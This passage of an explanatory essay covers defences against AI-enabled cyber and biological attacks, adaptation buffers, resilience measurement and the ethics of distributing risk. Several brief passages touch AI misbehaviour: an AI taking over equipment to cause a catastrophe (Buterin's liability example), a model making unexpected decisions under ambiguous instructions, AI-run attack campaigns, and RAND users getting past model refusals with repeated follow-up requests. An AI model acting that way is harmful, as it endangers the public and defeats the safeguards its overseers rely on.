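Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. Avoidance makes the attack harder to start or less attractive. Governments can agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and they can get better at spotting intruders before they do damage. Punishment counts as avoidance because the threat of it has to deter attackers before they act, though small groups may fear retaliation less than states do, as the paper points out.

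If the group attacks anyway, defence reduces its chance of success. Grid operators can use AI to find and patch flaws in their own systems, and they can warn one another about new attack methods. If the intruders still cut the power, remedy limits the damage. Hospitals switch to backup generators, engineers follow a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme spreads the losses.

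Suppose avoidance stops half of all attempts, defence defeats 80% of the rest, and remedy cuts the damage from each success to 30% of what it would have been. Expected damage falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3% of its original level, although no single measure is especially reliable. Combining measures in this way works well for blackouts, where the aim is to reduce total damage, but badly for attacks where even one success is intolerable. With the same avoidance and defence, a hundred attempts to release a pandemic virus would still lead to ten releases.

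Remedy also protects some things better than others. A bank can refund stolen savings, but nobody can bring back a patient who died when a ventilator lost power. People who know that recovery plans work can therefore feel assured about their property and public services, but their physical safety depends much more on avoidance and defence.

### What to speed up and what to slow down

Bostrom calls his plan to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones "differential technological development". It can make sense even if people eventually invent everything that is possible, because the order still matters. A general method for making vaccines quickly is far more useful if it arrives five years before an easily made virus than five years after. If protection can't come first, shortening the gap still helps, because other precautions or luck may keep people safe until it arrives. *Differential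 technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gives low-emission energy as an example of how the relative timing of technologies can reduce harm.

Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) adds the condition that technologies favouring defence should not give more power to central authorities. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks these authorities are often a source of danger themselves. One of his examples is the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air.

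He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people stop without a lockdown. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and a software update lets pocket testers detect the new virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to shrink the outbreak. The idea is plausible, as the earlier example of combining filters with a vaccine showed.

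Buterin opposes slowing technology in general because he thinks growth has done enormous good and that whoever secretly ignores a slowdown will get ahead. AI safety researchers replied that defenders may have only a few years before AI becomes extremely dangerous, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism he received. He would start by making people legally liable for damage done with AI. If he were convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. This resembles the shared nuclear launch codes that Deudney has discussed.

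Experts disagree about AI's dangers and probably always will. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore argue that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right. Early warning systems and whistleblower protections meet this standard, but Narayanan and Kapoor think strict limits on who can have powerful AI do not, because one leak or one cheaper training method could defeat those limits. They admit that some of their own proposals, such as releasing more open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

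The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) points out that automated tools anyone could download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders adopted these tools so widely that the tools strengthened security, though at one point during the change fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites. The precedent is encouraging, but finding flaws improves security only if defenders repair them.

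### A programme for pandemics

The most detailed plan for biology, *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022), combines resilience with strict controls. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates could already follow the simplest published methods for making a virus. He thought the only knowledge they lacked was a credible example of a virus that would start a new pandemic, and he expected researchers to publish such examples within a decade unless governments intervened.

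He therefore proposes to delay the danger through a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic viruses and compulsory screening of DNA orders. He thinks universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

For detection, Esvelt proposes reading all the genetic material in samples such as airport wastewater and looking for any sequence that grows exponentially. This doesn't require a list of known dangers, so it could catch a previously unknown virus. He estimates that a broad system would cost about two billion dollars a year, and one covering only air travellers perhaps a tenth of that or less.

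His plan for defence is to keep food, water, power, policing and health care going while the outbreak dies out. Roughly 10% of Americans do this essential work, and they would need reliable masks or respirators. Other people can stay at home only as long as these workers feel safe enough to come to work. He estimates that equipment for one-seventh of the population would cost less than $300 a person.

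Esvelt also hopes ultraviolet lamps could clean the air in every shared building. Certain short wavelengths kill viruses but barely penetrate skin. In laboratory tests, a small dose removes about 90% of the germs, and a second equal dose removes about 90% of those left. He expects employers to pay for the lamps, because common infections cost the American economy around $2,000 per worker each year.

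At Esvelt's 2022 prices, however, the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker if ten people work in that space. The lamps would have to prevent at least half of all the losses to pay for themselves. Esvelt was relying on cheaper LED versions, whose efficiency had to improve at least fiftyfold. When he wrote, nobody had tested how much the lamps reduce infection among people.

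### How long do defenders have?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains how delay and resilience fit together. She accepts that AI may help terrorists commit terrible attacks, but doubts that anyone can keep dangerous models scarce for long, because a terrorist needs only a fixed level of AI capability and the cost of reaching any given level falls quickly.

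Toner illustrates the difference from nuclear weapons by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She suggests treating the time between a capability's appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread, or by forecasting it earlier so that they can start work before any model has it. If they start as soon as the buffer does, then:

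**exposure = time needed to strengthen defences − adaptation buffer**

If the answer is zero or less, defenders are ready in time. Every month they delay starting adds a month to their exposure. The table uses invented preparation times and a six-month buffer, which is within AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyber tasks.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposure with a six-month buffer | Exposure with a twelve-month buffer |
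|---|---|---|---|
| Software that updates itself | 1 month | None | None |
| Rebuilding a small hospital's network | 12 months | 6 months | None |
| Replacing all of a hospital's scanners | 10 years | 9.5 years | 9 years |

In the earlier hypothetical case, a million capable people produced one successful attack every ten years on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 5% during six months of exposure and 61% during nine and a half years. Doubling the buffer removes the whole 5% for the network but only reduces the 61% for the scanners to 59%. Delay is therefore most valuable where defenders are nearly fast enough already. (The calculation overstates the risk for scanners, because it ignores the ones the hospital replaces along the way.)

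Even a quick repair doesn't help people who don't install it. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health trusts, according to Britain's National Audit Office. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited. Some medical equipment also ran old software that hospital staff couldn't update themselves.

Industrial controllers can stay in service for decades, so their owners can't rely on replacing them in time. But owners may be able to move old controllers onto a separate network within weeks, which would shorten the exposure far more than having a few extra months to prepare.

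Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Defenders might also face several threats at once and have to divide the same experts and money among them.

A model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the lag also determines whether faster research makes people safer. In the model, large organisations defend with the latest science, and small ones attack with science that is *T* years old. If science grows at a rate *g* each year and is equally useful for attack and defence, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is (1 + *g*)^*T*^. With a ten-year lag, that ratio is 1.10 if science grows by 1% a year and 1.34 if it grows by 3%. Under these assumptions, slowing science would reduce safety because it would shrink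 the defenders' advantage.

The model can also include AI that gives small groups some or all of what they lack. If AI provides half, the ratio falls from 1.34 to 1.15. If it provides everything, the ratio is 1 however fast science grows, and the argument for speed no longer holds. The model's assumption that large organisations use new science only for defence is also optimistic.

### What exists so far, and how to measure it

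Most of the measured results from 2025 and 2026 concern software, and they are mixed. AI can now repair some flaws without human help, but maintainers have fixed few of the flaws that Project Glasswing found. Kapoor and Narayanan judged in May that Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants were important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies still lacked the capacity to defend themselves. They also called the American government's record on resilience underwhelming.

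Governments have both added and cut funding for biological defence. In June 2025 Britain announced £1 billion for a new biosecurity centre. Two months later, the American health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, although some of the fastest COVID-19 vaccines to be developed used mRNA. Private investors have shown some interest too. 80,000 Hours reported in 2024 that Entrepreneur First, which helps people found technology companies, had started a programme for defensive technology inspired by Buterin's first essay on the subject.

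Budgets indicate how much effort governments are making, but a society can spend a great deal and remain fragile. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a country's readiness for AI-related risks under three headings. Vulnerability covers conditions that expose the country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what it can use immediately after an attack, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, including training and the screening of DNA orders.

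The researchers applied the framework to Australia using public data. They found several apparent weaknesses, including medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity, but couldn't say whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined an adequate level and many of their sources only ranked countries against one another. They found detailed figures on health security but no equally detailed cybersecurity index. Some of the proposed indicators are also crude. For example, the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a website for sharing code, is a poor measure of how many could stop an attack.

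Such indicators can mislead even when the data are good. The Global Health Security Index, which Gandhi and colleagues used for Australia, ranked the United States first and Britain second in 2019 for readiness against epidemics. Both countries then had high death rates from COVID-19. Their impressive laboratories and plans didn't guarantee good decisions.

A more direct test is to measure how much of a service survives a disruption. A hospital that loses 80% of its services for ten days loses the equivalent of eight full days of care. If backups and practice reduced the loss to 40% of services for two days, it would lose 0.8 days of care, or 90% less. Hospitals could measure this in drills, though staff who expect a drill will probably look better prepared than they are.

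### What resilience can't do

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were five such weapons, and the chance of developing an adequate defence against each were an independent 90%, the chance of having adequate defences against all five would be only 59%.

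Resilience doesn't have to cover every danger by itself, though. Nobody can make a city withstand a nuclear explosion, but states can still restrict access to uranium. Resilience offers no good solution in the hardest cases, where the means of attack are widely available and no defence works, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

Research meant for defence can also help attackers. Esvelt describes a government-funded project to find animal viruses that could cause pandemics, publish their genetic sequences and rank them by threat, so that others could prepare. He thinks such work would probably kill a hundred times as many people as it saved, because most of the viruses would never reach humans naturally, whereas a terrorist could use the list. That estimate depends on how many people would misuse the list, which is largely guesswork. Still, the risk he describes is a reason for defenders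 to prefer masks, air filters and general detection, which reveal little about how to make any particular virus. Software defenders have less choice, because they usually have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

Funding for defence tends to come late. The United States created Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion fund for medical countermeasures, in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001. Voters notice disasters but rarely notice when good preparation has kept one minor. Kapoor and Narayanan add that restricting a company may take only an order from the executive, while resilience needs legislators to fund it and many agencies to cooperate. They conclude that Americans should get better at ordinary policymaking. That would help, but it could easily take longer than an adaptation buffer lasts.

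Delay and resilience are therefore more useful together than apart. A temporary restriction only has to last until the defences are ready, but if nobody strengthens them in the meantime, it merely postpones the attacks. The small hospital in the table needed 12 months to strengthen its defences and had six. A three-month delay in the capability's spread, plus enough money to finish the work three months sooner, would remove its exposure. Toner supports limited delays of this kind, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They still disagree with supporters of stricter control about how far governments should go to enforce a delay.

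Resilience also moves costs from the people who create a danger to those who might suffer from it. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but somebody has to pay for the hospital's generator and new network. Buterin suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. He reasons that they are more certain to have money than an anonymous AI user, and that liability would give them a strong incentive to secure their systems. This may well be true of a power company, but a rural clinic might know exactly what it needed to fix and be unable to afford it.

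## Whose security counts, and what may others be made to bear for it?

A rural clinic that can't afford to repair its network is less secure than a city hospital, even if the same criminals threaten both. A policy can make a country more secure on average and still leave the clinic's patients worse off. Philosophers disagree about when it is acceptable to leave people with such a risk, or to ask them to give something up so that others are safer.

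### A right that other rights depend on

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argues that every person can demand security. He calls a right basic if people need it in order to enjoy any other right. A citizen who expects a beating for attending a meeting doesn't enjoy freedom of assembly, even if the constitution guarantees it. In the chapter *Security and Subsistence*, Shue describes physical security as a right not to be subjected to murder, torture, rape or assault. He argues that people have an equally good claim to subsistence, which includes clean water and adequate food. On his account, a government couldn't justify cutting off people's food or water to pay for security.

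If rights are worth little without security, it might seem that they should give way whenever security is at stake. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* argues that people enter the social contract for the sake of security, so there is no balance to strike between personal safety and liberty. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, uses Shue's analysis to examine the worry that rights must give way to security.

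Waldron replies elsewhere that a necessary condition doesn't deserve absolute priority. If we value security for the sake of our rights, it would be perverse to devote all our resources to security and leave none for the rights. Meeting a necessary condition is also pointless if the goal will never be reached. Waldron would have to start astronaut training now to visit the moon, but he has no reason to train because he will never go. By the same reasoning, a government can't defend a permanent ban on public meetings as a step towards letting people enjoy them safely.

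He adds that people also value survival for itself and fight to stay alive even when they have no prospect of freedom. Some claims to safety therefore don't depend on Shue's argument. But that argument, like Hobbes's, is strongest for people in serious danger now.

### Who gives up liberty, and who gains safety?

Politicians often describe such choices as balancing liberty against security. Waldron (2010), in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, warns that this way of talking has a "treacherous logic". It begins with sacrifices hardly anyone minds, such as taking off shoes at an airport, but officials have used the same logic to justify detention without trial and abusive interrogation.

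In the easy cases, the people who give up some liberty also become safer. A driver who has to wear a seat belt loses a little freedom and is less likely to die in a crash. Every passenger who puts up with airport screening is also safer for it. Waldron contrasts this with a passenger who sees some Muslim men praying before a flight and complains until the airline removes them. She may gain a little security, but the men are the ones who lose liberty.

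Ordinary politics also produces winners and losers. For example, a new road may ruin the restaurants along the old one. Waldron thinks the liberty cases are more serious because they often involve rights, which are supposed to limit what a majority can take from a few people for its own benefit. He quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who pointed out that someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later. Society isn't a single person, so if the state imprisons an innocent man to protect others, he gets nothing in return.

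Counter-terrorism measures also make some people less safe. In July 2005, police in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom they had mistaken for a terrorist suspect.

Protection is also less evenly shared than Olson's account of public goods suggests. Waldron mentions poor people in Israel who still had to take the bus when terrorists were attacking buses. He suggests replacing the image of scales with a "distributive matrix" showing how much liberty and security each group has before and after a policy. Macdonald, in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, also rejects the scales for analysing these decisions.

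A matrix is particularly useful for assessing restrictions on defensive tools, because people who lose access may lose security rather than liberty. When allied hospitals lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, some lost protection so that Americans might be better protected.

Waldron doesn't rule out governments asking one person to bear a burden for another. A traveller with a deadly infection gains little from quarantine, but most people would accept quarantining her briefly if it was necessary and the state looked after her. He thinks some methods, such as torture, are wrong however much security they bring. In other cases, a government using the matrix has to explain its policy to the people who lose most, who may be very few.

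### Moral security

A security policy that treats people as suspects can also harm them, even if nobody arrests them. In *Moral Security*, Wolfendale argues that the right to security should include "moral security", roughly the assurance that other people and institutions recognise that you matter. A woman has it objectively if, for example, the courts punish a violent crime against her as severely as the same crime against anyone else. She has it subjectively if she believes that her community and its institutions take her interests seriously.

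Wolfendale includes recognition of people's basic needs, their rights, and their credibility when they describe what has happened to them. She leaves out social esteem, because an insult can hurt someone without denying that they have rights.

Being believed matters for physical safety too. If the police rarely believe a certain group of victims, attackers have little reason to fear punishment for harming them. The same could happen with new technology. If police treated fake sexual images as a prank, the women in those images and other women would learn that nobody was likely to protect them.

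People can be wrong about how secure they are. Someone who has been treated as inferior for years may come to think she deserves it, and so feel morally secure when she isn't. Conversely, some Americans fear Muslim immigrants and think the government is neglecting their safety, although Wolfendale considers the danger tiny. She argues that their fear doesn't justify policies that treat all Muslims as dangerous, especially when there is little evidence that the policies work. Such policies can even spread fear, as in an example she borrows from Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, in which a man puts bars on his windows and his neighbour copies him, although burglary is no more common than before.

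Waldron asked Wolfendale whether moral security was anything more than being treated morally. She answers that we have an interest in not being attacked, and a separate interest in living among institutions that recognise our right not to be attacked. This seems right, since a man who has never been robbed may still know that the police would ignore him if he were. Baldwin would probably worry that this makes the concept of security too broad. The idea is easiest to defend where losing that recognition also puts people in danger, as when the police don't believe them.

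### One expected death, spread in two ways

Most decisions about dual-use tools change people's chances of harm without harming anyone for certain. In *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff survey what philosophers have said about imposing such risks. Almost everything we do puts others at some risk, so a right against all risk would forbid us to drive to work. Adding up everyone's burdens and benefits avoids this problem, but it ignores who bears the burdens.

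Suppose one policy exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, and another exposes a thousand people to a one-in-a-thousand risk:

**1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 expected death**

If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is about 63% under both policies. Someone who judges policies by total expected deaths has no reason to prefer either.

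Contractualists ask instead whether we could justify a policy to each person it affects. T. M. Scanlon, the best-known defender of this approach, compares people's objections one at a time rather than adding them together. A contractualist who compares risks in advance would spread the risk widely, because each of the thousand has an objection a thousand times as strong as that of each of the million. But some contractualists compare what finally happens to people. Somebody will probably die under either policy, and that person's objection is equally strong in both cases.

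Judging a policy only by the risk each person faces in advance can also seem too permissive. Suppose we know that a policy will kill exactly one of a million people, but not which one. Each person might accept it for a small benefit, but we would be trading somebody's life for a million small benefits.

A defender of rights could say that nobody may impose a risk above some limit, such as one in 100,000. This limit would protect the thousand but not the million. One problem is that small risks accumulate. A thousand activities, each with a one-in-a-million risk, would together expose a person to about the same danger as the one-in-a-thousand policy. Geistfeld argues in *The Tort Entitlement to Physical Security as the Distributive Basis* that regulators, criminal courts and civil courts have to coordinate to protect people from the cumulative danger.

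Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, takes a more flexible view. He thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians, for instance, accept some danger from ambulances and can call one when they need it. This view fits with that of the legal scholar Keating (2019), who objects to the assumption that we must either count costs efficiently or forbid every trade-off that risks a life.

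These views apply to a hypothetical company deciding whether to publish an AI model's parameters. Publishing would help attackers, while keeping the model closed would leave some hospitals unable to defend themselves. Either choice would lead to one expected death, but the two choices put different people at risk.

| Basis for the decision | Publishing endangers a million people, withholding endangers a thousand | Publishing endangers a thousand people, withholding endangers a million |
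|---|---|---|
| Total expected deaths | No preference | No preference |
| Strongest objection in advance | Publish | Withhold |
| Strongest objection afterwards | Almost no preference | Almost no preference |
| Right against imposed risks above one in 100,000 | Either is allowed | Withhold |
| Hansson's fair system | Depends on who benefits | Depends on who benefits |

The two choices differ in the rights-based row because many defenders of rights think endangering people is worse than failing to help them. A company that withholds its model fails to help the hospitals, but it hasn't created their attackers. This distinction is weaker if the company has already made those attackers more dangerous, for example by publishing an earlier model.

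Publishing a model with cyber capabilities and withholding it may put the same people at risk. Publication can expose a small clinic to more attackers, while withholding the model can take away the clinic's cheapest way to find its own security flaws. The choice then depends less on moral theory than on practical details, especially whether the clinic has anyone who could use the model.

Restrictions on dangerous biological knowledge are easier to justify. An engineered pandemic could endanger nearly everyone, including people who gain nothing from open research, and a company can still give vaccine researchers supervised access.

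The risks from a pandemic also aren't independent. If either all million people die or none do, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. The expected number of deaths is still one, and each person's risk is unchanged. However, a disaster on that scale would also destroy families, hospitals and whole towns, which gives us a reason to avoid it beyond the expected deaths and each person's risk.

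### What do suppliers owe?

The criminal is mainly to blame for an attack, but the supplier of the tools may share the blame. The philosopher Seumas Miller, who has written about dual-use science, starts from the ordinary duty not to harm people and argues that we also have a duty not to give others the means to do harm that we can foresee. This duty can't be absolute, because nearly every useful object can hurt someone. A shopkeeper may sell kitchen knives to strangers, but not to a man who has just threatened to stab his brother.

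Most suppliers of dual-use tools fall between these cases. They don't know which customers are dangerous, but they know some probably are. Their duty to take care should be stronger if the possible harm is severe, if they could cheaply prevent it, and if few others could supply the same thing.

Miller also thinks responsibility in science is often joint, shared by researchers, companies and governments. On this view, developers whose small advances add up to a dangerous capability are jointly responsible for the result if they could foresee it, even if each release added hardly any risk. Since a developer can rarely prevent the result alone, its main duty may be to support common rules.

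Shue's account of duties helps show what suppliers might owe. He thinks every basic right requires people to avoid depriving others of it, to protect them from being deprived, and to help those who have been. An AI company could avoid contributing to attacks by testing a model before release and training it to refuse harmful requests. It could help protect people by reporting flaws to software maintainers, and it could help pay for victims' recovery when its precautions fail.

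Refusals alone are a modest precaution. In the experiment in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, the AI refused requests from half of the participants who used it. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up requests, which slowed them down. RAND recommends that companies continue to develop advanced cyber capabilities but prevent their models from enabling new would-be attackers, and doing both is hard when a beginner can ask a model to do the advanced work.

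Warnings offer even less protection. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot's release notes for Kimi K3 say that the model may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and advise users to set explicit limits. This may help a careful business avoid an accident, but it doesn't protect other people from a criminal user, since they never saw the warning and couldn't have acted on it.

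A volunteer who maintains a free security tool can't compensate every victim of its misuse, and a duty to do so would probably end the project. A company that earns billions from a model can reasonably be asked to do more, particularly for people who face the added danger and get little benefit from the model.

### Organisations at the trailing edge

Many of those people depend on what *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls "trailing-edge organisations", which use old software, employ too few security staff and install updates slowly. The paper cites a British government survey which found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the past year.

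Neglecting security was often a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and small targets weren't worth their time. Suppose an attacker could expect to extort $1,000 from a clinic. An attack that took 20 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour would lose money. If AI could make an attempt for $85 and one attempt in ten succeeded, each success would cost $850 and the attack would be profitable. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, because investigators often rely on a hacker's habits and reused code.

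Large organisations can lag behind on security. In March 2017, the credit reporting agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in its software and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed an old web application. Attackers broke in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the break-in. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a full inventory of equipment, but Equifax hadn't finished either.

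AI could have kept that inventory, and Murphy and Stone accept that it will help defenders in other ways. But every organisation has to adapt these tools to its own systems, which takes money and staff that trailing-edge organisations lack. An article in Lawfare argues that large organisations have more network data for defensive AI to analyse, and that AI makes the least difference when states attack well-funded targets.

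There is only partial evidence so far for Murphy and Stone's prediction. Woodward and Rogoyski found that AI-run campaigns up to mid-2026 exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which are common in trailing-edge organisations. But the best-documented campaign, GTG-1002, targeted technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and governments rather than small clinics. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also warns that AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders is hard to measure.

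### When is it in everyone's interest to help?

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1983 why strong defenders sometimes benefit from helping weak ones. He imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a dike along a separate stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good:

**protection for everyone = height of the lowest dike**

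If nine landowners have dikes three metres high and the tenth has a dike of one metre, the nine gain nothing by building higher. They would do better to pay to raise the tenth dike. But each would prefer that the other eight paid, so they may need a tax or a binding agreement.

Some protection works the opposite way. Everyone benefits from the single best effort, so Hirshleifer called it a best-shot good. For example, one skilled team that repairs an operating system can protect every clinic that installs the update.

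Computer networks resemble Hirshleifer's island when organisations are closely connected. Suppose a hospital gives ten suppliers access to its systems. Nine of them each have a 2% chance per year of letting an attacker in, and the tenth has a 20% chance.

| What the hospital pays for | Chance of a break-in each year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| Halving the risk from each of the nine stronger suppliers | 27% |
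| Bringing the weakest supplier down to 2% | 18% |

If a break-in costs the hospital $1 million on average, improving the weakest supplier is worth about $150,000 a year to the hospital alone. Murphy and Stone describe a real case of such dependence on suppliers. In 2014, developers quickly fixed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Some users of industrial equipment had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to pass on the fix, and others never got it because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

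Self-interest doesn't always lead to help, because a hospital could drop its least secure supplier instead. That would protect the hospital but might bankrupt a small firm. Countries can't cut themselves off as easily from infectious disease, so a rich country has a strong selfish reason to pay for disease monitoring in a poor one. If the poor country misses an outbreak, travellers may carry the disease abroad before anyone knows about it.

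Harm to outsiders can also justify public action when an organisation sees little reason to improve its own security. After the 2021 cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline, drivers across the American South rushed to buy petrol. The Equifax breach exposed the records of millions of people who had never chosen to deal with the company. Companies often don't pay for such harm, so they spend too little on preventing it.

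Fairness doesn't require taxpayers to rescue every such company. Equifax could afford better security, and a government could reasonably have required it to install patches or made it pay more for the damage. A poor clinic needs money or staff as well as rules, since a fine would only leave it with less to spend on repairs.

Suppose the clinic's network isn't connected to anything important and its patients are too poor to attract other investors. Repairing it would make hardly anyone else safer, so the reason to help has to be fairness to the patients. They didn't choose the clinic's software or decide to publish the tools that attackers use, and many have no other clinic nearby. By Hansson's standard, a society that allows those tools to spread because they benefit most people should pay to protect the patients.
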